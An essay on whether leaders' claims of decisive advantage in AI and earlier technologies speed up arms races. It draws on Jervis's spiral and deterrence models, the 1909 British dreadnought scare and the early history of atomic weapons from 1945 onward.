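# Leaders' Claims of Decisive Technological Advantage and Whether They Fuel an AI Arms Race

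## How a claim of decisive advantage could speed up an arms race

In the first line of *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the Trump administration wrote that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ..." (AI). Leaders have talked about new technology in this way for more than a century. British politicians did so about German battleships in 1909. American leaders did so about the atomic bomb, Soviet bombers and missiles, missile defences and, in the 1980s, Japanese computers.

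People who study such statements disagree about their effects. Some believe that talk of dominance frightens rivals into building faster, so a leader who announces a race can help start one or speed it up. Others think leaders are describing a contest that already exists. Sceptics think great powers compete whatever anyone says, and that the speeches make hardly any difference. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were early in treating the talk and the race as separate dangers, but they acknowledged that the talk reflected real changes, such as China's announcement of ambitious goals for AI.

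### The main terms

A decisive advantage is a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up. Writers on AI often call this a "decisive strategic advantage" and usually expect it to come from one of two future technologies. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) take the prospect of a decisive advantage seriously, mainly because AI that improves AI could quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. They also cite doubters. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal the technology before the leader can benefit from it. A rival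 may act on a leader's claim of decisive advantage before it is clear who is right.

An arms race is a contest in which two or more rivals build up weapons or military technology faster than they otherwise would, in response to one another. Two countries that both buy more tanks, but not in response to each other, are not in an arms race. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson modeled arms races with equations in which each side's spending rises with the other's. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of the literature, finds that scholars tend to agree that the AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. They do accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI.

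A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Robert Jervis (1978) contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors, whereas a state that builds a navy to protect its shipping unavoidably threatens every other state with a coast to raid or trade to cut off. The two states can then fall into a spiral in which each side's reaction raises the other's fear and spending.

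Threat inflation means describing a danger as greater than the evidence supports, whether knowingly or not. Rendall and colleagues think some Americans who warn of a Chinese dash for superintelligence are sincere, while others may be exaggerating on purpose.

### When tough talk provokes and when it deters

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes two ways that states' mistakes can lead to conflict. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting better behaviour, but the rival becomes angry or frightened and behaves worse. The first state decides that it was too mild and threatens harder, until two governments with only minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, the state is too soft. It makes concessions, the rival takes them for weakness and asks for more, and when the state finally stands firm, the rival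 does not believe it.

Jervis was writing about threats and concessions in general, and boasts about technology are a special case. For such boasts, the spiral view predicts that a leader who promises dominance will scare the rival into arming. The deterrence view predicts that the same promise will persuade the rival that competing is hopeless, and that modest language would tempt it to compete.

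Jervis's 1978 article gives a reason to think that claims of decisive advantage are unusually provocative. He treated the choice between arming and restraint as a game with four outcomes: both states hold back, both arm, or either one arms alone. He advised a state that wants mutual restraint to play down both what it would gain by arming alone and what it would lose if its rival did. A leader who announces that a technology will give its first owner lasting superiority does the opposite, making the gain from being first and the loss from being second seem very large. A rival that believes the claim then has good reason to race, even if it would have been content for no one to have the technology.

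Talk can also narrow the choices that officials consider. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It discussed what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, or if both did, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would.

Leaders also tend to assume that a rival knows they mean no harm. In 1949 a senator asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson whether any nation not planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson said no, and that any nation that complained should remember the Bible's line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. A government that reasons this way will take a rival's alarm as evidence of bad intentions and arm in response.

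The spiral view is not right in every case. Jervis himself pointed to Britain in the 1930s, where leaders who blamed the First World War on misunderstanding treated Hitler as having limited and legitimate grievances. Whether the spiral or the deterrence model applies depends largely on the rival. A threat will give a state that is broadly satisfied with its position a reason to arm, but a state that wants to overturn the existing order will see conciliation as an opportunity. A government can rarely be sure which kind of rival it faces, according to Good Authority's *The spiral vs. deterrence model in international relations* (2024).

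According to the MIT OpenCourseWare teaching note *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, threats are safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state is only testing whether others have noticed. Conciliation may be safer with an aggressor that sincerely believes it is the injured party. It also matters whether the rival's demands are legitimate, both in fact and in its own eyes. Concessions to a strong state are riskier than concessions to a weak one, because the strong state will assume its threats worked. They are riskier still when the thing conceded helps the rival take more. People who expect a lead in AI to be self-reinforcing rely on this last condition when they argue against holding back.

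However, the deterrence model assumes that the rival understands the speaker to be satisfied with the existing order, as Glaser (1992) notes in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*. That assumption is hard to square with a published aim of global dominance. A Good Authority article faults the British prime minister Neville Chamberlain for paying too little attention to Hitler's rearmament and expansionist rhetoric before 1938. Officials in Beijing who applied the same lesson would read American speeches closely. Glaser's main criticism is that the two models leave out states that are greedy and frightened at once. Tough talk aimed at such a state might both restrain its ambition and increase its fear, and an observer would struggle to tell which effect was stronger.

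The effect of a claim also depends on its wording. A leader who says "we are ahead and nobody can catch us" gives a rival some reason to give up, but one who says "we are in a race, and the winner takes everything" implies that the rival could still win. The first line of the Action Plan makes the second kind of claim, so it seems more likely to spur rivals than to deter them.

Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers are always in a security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. If so, the United States and China would be competing over AI even if nobody had called it a race. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* offers a way to narrow the disagreement over how much leaders' claims matter. It separates spirals caused by the security dilemma itself, in which a state knows that its precautions endanger others and takes them anyway,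 from spirals caused by misperception. Speeches can do much more harm in the second kind, because they can create false beliefs about the rival.

### From a claim to a rival's response

For a speech to speed up an arms race, four things have to happen in turn: a leader makes a claim, estimates of the rival are revised, money is committed, and the rival responds. The sequence can break at any point.

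A leader's claim may be about the technology ("whoever has this will dominate"), the leader's own country ("we lead"), or a rival ("they are about to overtake us"). These claims are likely to have different effects, but leaders often don't distinguish between them.

An intelligence estimate is an official judgement of what a rival has or will have; in the United States the formal version is the National Intelligence Estimate. A claim can change an estimate by directing analysts' attention or by supplying an assumption where facts are missing. The Action Plan, for instance, has American agencies collect intelligence on advanced foreign AI projects. AI leaves unusual room for assumption because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count it as they count planes or missiles. A claim may also fail to change an estimate. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington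 an AI race*, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public funds to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. Sometimes the estimate comes first, and a leader repeats its private conclusions in public.

A claim of decisive advantage can speed up an arms race by attracting money. In the older cases, this mostly meant that a government bought weapons or equipment with funds voted by a legislature. Much of the money for AI is private, so a claim can also influence investors. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* called the race "a convenient fiction that marshals money and minds".

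Finally, the rival has to do something it would not otherwise have done. It may respond symmetrically, by building the same kind of weapon, or asymmetrically, by finding a cheaper way to defeat or avoid it. It may also not react, or ask for talks. The sequence becomes a spiral only if the first side then makes new claims and estimates about the rival's response.

A leader's claim of decisive advantage has at least three audiences: the rival, the leader's own public and legislature, and the armed services and firms that want funding. The rival is seldom the main one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that in the United States the arms-race story is used mainly to oppose regulation at home. It cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said while announcing a 2025 hearing that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation rather than burden developers with European-style rules. The government's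 own wording also varies. The *AI Action Plan* refers to "military benefits" for whoever has the largest AI ecosystem, while the plan's official web page refers to "security benefits".

The rival still reads these statements. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant complained that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is one secondhand remark, and it isn't evidence of any decision in Beijing. But it fits a mechanism Glaser described, in which a hostile statement can matter without changing any leader's mind if it strengthens the hardliners in the rival's domestic arguments.

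### Evidence that the words mattered

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If a claim increased spending, spending should rise above its earlier trend after the claim was made. The Pentagon's request for AI funds rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. A claim published in July 2025 can't have caused any of that increase, but earlier warnings about China might have contributed to it, so timing alone is weak evidence.

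Documents are better evidence, especially minutes, budget papers and intelligence reports in which officials give the foreign leader's claim as a reason for what they did. Private papers are stronger evidence than public testimony, because an official who wants money from a legislature will cite a foreign threat whatever his real motive. The rival's papers usually matter most and become available last.

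The most persuasive evidence that a claim sped up an arms race is a new programme, with no earlier plan or budget line, started soon afterwards by people who cited the claim. Faster work on an existing programme is weaker evidence, and renaming an existing programme is not evidence.

These signs can have other explanations. Major weapons take years to develop, so a ship or missile that appears a year after a speech was almost certainly funded before the speech. The rival may also have learned the true state of the technology from spies and reacted to that instead of the public claim. A program that began before the claim would point to this explanation. During elections, candidates have a reason to say that the other party has let the country fall behind, and such claims often fade after the vote.

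The effect of industry lobbying is harder to separate from that of leaders' claims, because firms may be the source of both the claim and the demand for funds. The day after he attended President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, head of the AI company Scale AI, bought a full page in *The Washington Post* to tell him that America "Must Win the AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Such claims still matter, because lobbyists use them to persuade, but a president who repeats them may come late in a process that someone else started.

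The race may also have existed regardless of leaders' claims. When the Action Plan appeared, The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the contest or the importance of winning it. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage arguing that the story of a US-China race began as a fiction, and that the real race to AGI is mostly between US-based companies.

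The last rival explanation is that states respond to each other's actions rather than to leaders' claims. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls that stopped or limited the sale of advanced chips to China. Any Chinese effort since then to make chips at home therefore has an obvious cause other than speeches. Anyone who attributes the effort to speeches would need to identify a part of it that the controls cannot explain.

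## The British naval scare of 1909

In the winter of 1908 to 1909 the British government came to believe that Germany was secretly starting battleships ahead of its published timetable and might soon outnumber Britain in modern ones. The Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, had good evidence of the secret early starts but poor evidence that Britain might be outnumbered. Parliament still eventually paid for eight large ships, up from two the year before.

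### The Dreadnought and the new count

The Royal Navy brought HMS *Dreadnought* into service in 1906. According to Ross's *Dreadnought* (2004), earlier battleships had a main battery of four heavy guns and steamed at 18 knots. The new ship carried ten, could fire eight to one side, and reached 21 knots, so it could catch and outgun any older battleship.

Britain damaged its own naval lead when it introduced a new type of battleship, the dreadnought, in 1906. The Royal Navy had far more of the older battleships than Germany did, and counting only dreadnoughts left out most of that lead. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, defended the new count in a March 1909 speech printed in Hansard's *House of Commons* (1909), the official record of debates. He said the older ships were not obsolete, but that the new type had shortened their lives, as a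 better machine shortens the life of a factory's old plant. Eventually they would all be scrapped, and superiority would then depend on dreadnoughts alone. The navy also could not simply add the new ships to the old ones, because it had the crews and dockyards for only about fifty battleships, so each new ship would replace an old one.

The Spectator (1908) had already rejected this reasoning, warning that it would be fatal to count only dreadnoughts and ignore Britain's powerful fleet of older ships. Newer ships could also make dreadnoughts seem outdated in turn. By 1913 Winston Churchill, McKenna's successor, was telling the Commons that the latest "super-dreadnoughts" differed from dreadnoughts as much as dreadnoughts had from earlier ships, as The Spectator (1913) reported. But in 1909 both front benches counted only dreadnoughts, including battle cruisers, which were faster and carried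 similar guns. Without that way of counting, a forecast of 17 German ships would have frightened few people.

Britain measured its naval strength by the two-power standard, which from 1889 required a navy at least as large as any other two combined. At first the two powers in mind were mainly France and Russia. Germany became the main concern because of Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran its Imperial Naval Office. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) describes his plan. Laws of 1898 and 1900 committed Germany to a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which would give it a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea. Tirpitz expected this threat to make Britain accept Germany as an equal world power. A 1906 law provided for three large ships of the new type a year, and a 1908 law raised the rate to four for the next four years. Because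 the laws were published, other governments could work out years ahead how many ships Germany meant to have.

The Liberal government in London had meanwhile been building less. It laid down three large ships in its first year, three in its second and two in its third, partly because it hoped for a general agreement to limit arms. Germany laid down eleven in the same period. Arthur Balfour, leader of the Unionist (Conservative) opposition, said that while ministers were nursing "these empty hopes" Germany had been building shipyards. Jervis much later described this objection to concessions as part of the deterrence model.

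### What the Admiralty heard from Germany

In *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, the historian Matthew Seligmann examines the intelligence reports that reached London. Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909, and the navy had only £500 a year for secret work, so it relied mainly on its naval attaché in Berlin, who toured the German coast and visited any yards that would admit him.

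In their early reports, the attachés estimated Germany's shipbuilding capacity. In September 1905 Captain Reginald Allenby wrote that four private yards could lay down five battleships at once and that Germany could deliver ten within five years. A year later his successor, Commander Philip Dumas, thought German yards working as hard as they could would be able to produce nine battleships and three large armoured cruisers in two years and nine months, or six battleships in two years if they prioritised speed.

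These reports caused no alarm, because a dreadnought's heavy guns and their revolving mountings took longer to build than its hull. In Germany most of the work on guns and mountings fell to one firm, Krupp of Essen. In May 1906 H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly enlarging its gun plant. His firm made guns and mountings and stood to profit if Britain ordered more ships. Captain Henry Jackson, the officer who dealt with the letter, noted that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". The Admiralty had known of the extensions since 1905, and in August 1907 Dumas saw two new workshops going up, each with a floor of 22,000 square metres. When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the Director of Naval Intelligence, Captain Edmond Slade, remarked that he was only confirming information the department already had.

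Slade concluded from the new workshops that Germany could soon lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier, the Admiralty had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each taking two years.

News of early orders turned a worry about capacity into a scare. In late July 1908, rumours spread in Berlin that Germany would start a battleship ahead of schedule. Dumas, who was just leaving his post, later said that he had passed this on in London in the first week of August and had explained that the aim was to keep shipyard workers employed during a slump. Ten days later, Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, also gave slack work in the yards as the reason in a letter to McKenna, which supports Dumas's account. The Admiralty therefore had the innocent explanation from the start.

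On 13 October the *Berliner Tageblatt*, a Berlin newspaper, reported that two battleships due for ordering after 1 April 1909 already had builders. The new attaché, Captain Herbert Heath, confirmed it, and by January he was reporting that the Schichau yard in Danzig had begun collecting material, although the yard would not let him in.

The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers and former naval officer. In late February 1909 he visited the Blohm & Voss yard in Hamburg, where he saw no extra warship but thought the plating shop busier than its known orders justified. In Danzig the yard turned him away, so he walked out on the ice in front of it. From there he could see that the builders had launched a small cruiser early and begun the keel of a large battleship in its place, more than a month before the contract was due.

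Dawson had a commercial interest too. *Armaments Firms, the State* quotes his earlier complaint that Vickers had spent heavily on its works during the South African War and then received practically no further orders. Seligmann suggests that the Admiralty trusted him, unlike Mulliner, because of his naval background, but that background was weak protection against bias. Heath, however, had nothing to sell, and neither did an Argentine commission that toured German yards as a prospective buyer. The commission told the Admiralty that one ship was already four months into construction a month before Germany was due to order it.

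The Admiralty was also preparing early. According to Hansard (1909), it asked one British maker of gun mountings about extra capacity in November 1908, and in February 1909, weeks before Parliament debated the navy's budget, two firms began extending their plant after further talks with the government.

### The forecasts and the vote

On 16 March McKenna asked the Commons for £35.1 million, an increase of £2.8 million. He admitted that the government no longer knew how fast Germany was building. He said that two years earlier Germany had almost no slips (the sloping berths where yards build hulls) big enough for a dreadnought, and that it now had 14, with three more under construction.

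Forecasts for the spring of 1912 added the dreadnoughts Germany had already begun to those it might begin early. Germany had five under way from earlier programmes and four from that of 1908. If it had also begun the four ships of the 1909 programme early, it would have 13 in 1911. If it hurried the four ships of 1910 as well, it would have 17 by April 1912. Balfour argued that Germany had in effect started eight ships in 1908 and could start eight more in 1909, which would give it 21, or 25 if it began another four in April 1910. McKenna objected that German yards could not build that many.

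| Forecast for spring 1912 | German dreadnoughts | British dreadnoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Minister Asquith's "certainty" | 13 | 16 |
| What the government thought possible | 17 | 20, with four extra ships |
| What Balfour thought possible | 21, perhaps 25 | 20 |

Seligmann puts the British total at 18, between the two figures that ministers used. With 21 ships, Germany would have been ahead on all three counts.

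The higher forecasts relied on an assumption about how fast Germany could build dreadnoughts. A year earlier, Asquith had said that Germany needed 30 months to build one and Britain 24. He now withdrew that comparison because German yards and gun works had grown so much. Balfour assumed two years for both countries and insisted that any estimate use the same period for each.

The speeches weakened opposition among the MPs who voted on naval spending. A press cable in Papers Past's *Naval Rivalry* reported that most Labour members, and most of a group of MPs who wanted smaller armaments, were wavering in their plan to vote against the increase.

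The Unionists wanted more, and George Wyndham, one of their MPs, gave them the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". On 29 March the party moved a vote of censure demanding eight ships at once. The mover argued that Germany's intentions could change within months while a battleship took two years or more to build, so Britain had to prepare for what Germany could do (Hansard, 1909). Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, replied that Germany had told him it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Germany had also admitted promising two contracts early.

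Grey warned that Germany could gain a decisive advantage, though he did not use the phrase. He said the German fleet would have 33 dreadnoughts when complete, and Britain would have to rebuild its whole navy to match it. He argued that a superior German navy, backed by the German army, could end Britain's independence, while a superior British navy could never threaten Germany's because the British army was too small to exploit that superiority.

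In the same speech, Grey said that whenever a British government justified its spending by pointing at Germany, suspicion grew in both countries, and that some Germans already feared Britain was planning an attack. He was arguing that such talk feeds an arms race, though his own speech was an example of it. He suggested that the two admiralties exchange information about the progress of their ships directly, through their naval attachés.

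The cabinet had been fighting for months over how many ships to order. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, and Churchill thought four were enough. McKenna wanted six and then eight, and threatened to resign. On 15 January the Admiralty board's admirals signed a statement affirming that Germany had accelerated its shipbuilding, and they made it known that they would all resign if ministers ignored it. *Surpassing the German Challenge* (Seligmann and Epkenhans, 2024) calls the eventual compromise a face-saving formula, under which the government would order four ships at once and four more later "if needed".

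Asquith had told the Commons in March that he was asking for the second four dreadnoughts only because Germany might have 17. When McKenna confirmed the order in July, he mainly cited the fact that Italy and Austria had each announced four dreadnoughts (Hansard, *shipbuilding naval policy*). He now described a German acceleration of a single ship. In 1911 the Liberal MP Robert Harcourt asked why Britain had gone ahead with 20 ships if it accepted that Germany would have 13. McKenna replied that the matter was too complicated to explain in answer to a question (Hansard, 1911). The navy's budget for 1910–11 was £40.6 million, more than £5 million above the figure McKenna had apologised for when he introduced it (Hansard, 1910).

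### What Germany had built by 1912

Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, fewer than even the number Asquith had called certain, and it did not reach 21 until after the First World War had begun. American analysts repeated the error of overestimating a rival's arsenal with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s.

The mistake was to infer early delivery from early orders. Slade had seen "no reason" why Germany should not finish its ships in little more than two years, but German yards still took 36 to 40 months to build a large warship. Seligmann gives two causes that hardly appear in the Admiralty's surviving papers. The German navy kept changing designs and inspecting parts late, and the combine that made nearly all its armour plate had no competitor and delivered when it liked. The attachés had correctly reported that the workshops were excellent, but they said much less about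 paperwork and late deliveries.

McKenna had expected Germany to finish the four ships of its 1908 programme in the autumn of 1910. A year after his speech, the official German dates for them ran from June to August 1911, and the two ships promised early were due in April 1912, exactly three years after their formal contract date. Asked whether his own information supported these dates, McKenna said, in Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1910), that nothing could confirm or contradict a statement about the future and that "we have to accept the official dates". He had been less willing to accept German assurances in 1909. Churchill later explained, in Hansard (1912), that when McKenna compared German building speed with Britain's he had meant the potential rate and not the actual one, a difference few people who heard the original speech would have noticed.

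British yards also ran late. The Admiralty expected six new battleships in the financial year 1911–12 and got four, Hansard (1912) records.

### Whether the scare was contrived

Lloyd George dismissed the Admiralty's evidence as "contractors' gossip", and for a long time many historians similarly held that the naval lobby whipped up the scare to reverse several years of cuts. *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account on the campaigning website Arming All Sides, puts Mulliner at the centre. He had a new gun plant standing idle, lobbied for three years, and met Asquith at Downing Street on 3 March 1909, shortly before the enlarged naval budget came out. Mulliner encouraged this reading. In a letter that December, reported by the Gisborne Times (1909), he said interviews with ministers had led the government to accept his conclusions.

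The Downing Street meeting could at most have strengthened a case that others had made. Heath had confirmed the early orders in October 1908, the admirals had threatened to resign in January 1909, and by March the government was already committed to a larger programme. Coventry did not benefit at once either, and in July 1909 it still had no orders for heavy gun mountings, according to Hansard (1909).

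Seligmann's stronger evidence is what officials wrote when they had no one to persuade. Slade noted in his diary that Germany meant to lay down eight ships by the following Christmas. Sir Alfred Winsloe, an admiral on the board, gave the figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer. An internal Admiralty handbook of January 1913, written long after the money had been approved, still stated as fact that Germany had conditionally awarded two contracts in the autumn of 1908. McKenna also had a good deal to lose by changing sides, since he had made his name at the Treasury as an economiser and Asquith had sent him to the Admiralty largely to restrain it.

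The early orders were real as well. At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted to the German parliament that Schichau and Blohm & Voss had received promises of contracts months in advance. He said the promises were meant to get a better price, that no money would be paid until parliament approved it, and that if Schichau had started work early, it had done so to keep its workers.

This refutes the charge that the Admiralty invented its evidence, but some suspicions remain. Fisher's sincerity is the hardest to establish, because he changed his arguments to suit the moment and Seligmann has to infer his beliefs from how hard he fought. Fisher was also delighted by the result, and called McKenna's conversion "perhaps the greatest triumph ever known", though his delight doesn't show that he disbelieved the reports. Seligmann allows that admirals who already distrusted Germany may have found in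 the reports what they expected to find, but he thinks it likelier that they were being prudent after catching Tirpitz doing what he had always denied. Either way, the Admiralty inflated the threat, probably without knowing it, by reading each uncertain fact in the most alarming way.

Britain's eight ships could have deterred Germany from building faster only if German yards had the capacity to do so.

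### Whether Germany reacted, and what slowed the race

It is harder to show that the scare made Germany build more. The law of 1908 had already fixed the German rate at four large ships a year until 1911. Germany had also told London that its programme would stay the same whether Britain built a hundred dreadnoughts or none. Grey accepted this, and said that British spending depended on Germany's but not the reverse. Taken literally, his statement describes only Britain reacting to Germany, whereas in an arms race each side reacts to the other. But his statement is hard to reconcile with Tirpitz's plan, which measured the German fleet as a fraction of the British one.

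Money did more than anything else to settle the contest. The Liberals raised new taxes in 1909, which caused a constitutional crisis but showed that they could pay for whatever lead they wanted. Germany's political system made new taxes much harder to pass, and a growing number of critics there argued that the navy was needlessly antagonising Britain and that the army should come first. From 1912 the army got most of the new money. By March 1913 Britain had at least 60 per cent more completed dreadnoughts than Germany, as Churchill confirmed in Hansard (1913). When war began in 1914, Britain had 45 built or under construction and Germany had 26.

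Negotiation achieved little. In February 1912 Richard Haldane, the British war minister, went to Berlin to seek an agreement. Britain wanted to keep a clear superiority at a lower cost, Tirpitz blocked any compromise, and Germany went ahead with another navy law that year. Churchill then proposed a "naval holiday", a year in which neither country would start new battleships. The German ambassador in London reported that Churchill was serious, according to the International Churchill Society (2015), but 1914-1918-online treats all such talk after the failure of 1912 as propaganda.

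Arming All Sides quotes Tirpitz as answering that the holiday was "another dishonest British manoeuvre, like the Mulliner scare". If the quotation is accurate, it is the clearest sign that the alarm of 1909 did lasting harm. The alarm probably did not add a ship to the German programme, but it gave Tirpitz, who could veto an agreement, a reason to distrust the next British offer.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships after the war, though Germany was no longer a contender. It capped total tonnage in a ratio of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan and about 1.67 each for France and Italy.

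## The American atomic monopoly and the hydrogen bomb, 1945 to 1950

American and British officials began work on the atomic bomb because they feared that Germany might build one first. They kept this fear secret, whereas the British naval scare had been argued over in Parliament and the newspapers. By the time they learned that Germany would not, their own bomb was less than a year from completion. Its use pushed the Soviet Union into a crash programme to build one too.

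### The race against Germany

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists working in Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. A British government committee checked the argument and reported in July 1941 that such a bomb was feasible. President Roosevelt heard this in October and told his scientists to go ahead. This led to the Manhattan Project, the army-run programme that people now invoke when they propose a crash American effort to build AGI.

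Announcing the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, President Truman said that by 1942 "we knew that the Germans were working feverishly" on atomic energy for war. He called the contest "the battle of the laboratories" and said the United States had now won it (Speakola, 1945).

The German bomb project was tiny. The historian David Holloway, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview*, cites an estimate of about 1,000 people in total. In 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed for a bomb, and Heisenberg asked for so little money that Speer decided the scientists were not serious. Historians still argue over whether Heisenberg hid what he knew, misunderstood the physics or never tried hard. The Department of Energy (2010) concluded that Germany was little closer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning,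 and that Allied fears lasted until 1944, when the Alsos mission, a team sent to investigate the German project, dispelled them.

Truman was therefore describing the fear of 1942 and leaving out what the government had since found. The fear was defensible. German chemists had discovered fission, Germany had first-rate physicists, and nobody in Washington could see inside their laboratories. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, calls it "a reasonable fear". It was enough to start the American programme without any leader making a public claim. Germany did not respond, so only the United States was seriously racing.

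### What American leaders said about the bomb

After the public learned of the bomb, American leaders spoke of it as something they were looking after for the world. In an October 1945 speech reported by TIME, Truman called it "a sacred trust" and hoped that nations would one day outlaw atomic weapons. Earlier that month he had said that the United States would not tell other countries how to make the bomb. TASS, the Soviet news agency, included that refusal in its digest of the American press.

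James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, was blunter in private. Holloway says Byrnes believed he could use the bomb to put political pressure on Moscow. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) show him telling colleagues on 10 October that he had begged the Secretary of War not to recommend international talks, because he first wanted to see whether "a decent peace" was possible. James Forrestal, the navy secretary, asked whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper". Two weeks later, Byrnes described a visit from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb (State Department, 1945). Oppenheimer thought someone should have approached Stalin a month before. Byrnes had replied that he admired Oppenheimer as a scientist but that Oppenheimer did not know the facts of international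 affairs.

Delay seemed to carry little risk if the monopoly would last, and most officials thought it would. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected their forecasts of how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, gave three different forecasts in three months.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
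| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | About 1955 in normal peacetime conditions |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

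Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it, according to War on the Rocks. They tested a bomb on 29 August 1949.

The people with the most secret information made some of the worst forecasts. Groves knew that he controlled about 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he correctly judged that ore and heavy industry would be the main Soviet difficulties. But he did not allow for Stalin's power to overcome them by depriving the rest of a ruined economy. He also seems not to have taken account of Soviet spies, though he knew more about them than most. He assumed that the Soviets would work at an ordinary pace, whereas the British Admiralty in 1909 had assumed that German workshops would work at full capacity.

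Institutional interests also skewed the estimates. The new Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it to take much longer. Many forecasters never said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, so they could keep predicting "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949.

### The Soviet project before and after Hiroshima

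Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before the Americans had one. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would explode, but the German invasion that June stopped their work. In October a Soviet agent in London passed on the report of Britain's MAUD Committee on building a bomb. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief, suspected a trap, and the army was trying to keep the Germans out of Moscow, so the Soviet government did not act on the report for almost a year.

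News of German research helped to change that by making Stalin think seriously about resuming nuclear work, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. On 28 September 1942 he ordered scientists to find out whether a uranium bomb was possible. Fear of a German bomb had now started atomic programmes in both the United States and the Soviet Union, which would soon be each other's main enemy.

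Stalin's wartime atomic project stayed small. Holloway estimates that it had about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. But espionage kept the project well informed. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Other agents reported that the Americans would test it around 10 July, and the test took place on 16 July.

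Stalin already knew what Truman meant when, at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, he mentioned a weapon of unusual destructive force. Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would use it on Japan, while the British foreign secretary recalled only a thank-you and Stalin's interpreter only a nod. Three Soviet participants later wrote that Stalin spoke afterwards of speeding up the Soviet atomic project, but the historian David Holloway has found no sign that Stalin acted on this before Hiroshima. Holloway has also found no evidence that Soviet spies knew of the plan to bomb Japan.

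Two weeks after Hiroshima, on 20 August, Stalin signed a decree of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945). It put Beria in charge of a nine-man Special Committee with power over everything from uranium prospecting to "the development and production of an atomic bomb". It also gave him control of all foreign intelligence on the subject. No other body could interfere or even ask for information without special permission. In January 1946 Stalin told Igor Kurchatov, the scientific director, to work on a Russian scale and spare no expense. In 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, some 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany.

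Houghton notes that the first Soviet test came four years after the decree, half the time American intelligence had predicted. Kurchatov had promised it for 1947, so from Moscow's point of view it was badly late. Khariton and Kurchatov followed the American plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly.

### What the explosion changed and what the speeches changed

Stalin had decided in 1942 to find out about a bomb, and his scientists were competent to build one. The Soviet effort expanded into a crash programme in August 1945 because the United States had used the weapon. Truman announced the bombing the same day, so dates alone cannot separate the effect of his words from that of the explosion. The earlier evidence can, because Stalin had known for months what the Americans were building and had not started a crash programme. In an interview for American Experience's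 *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway said that Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against them.

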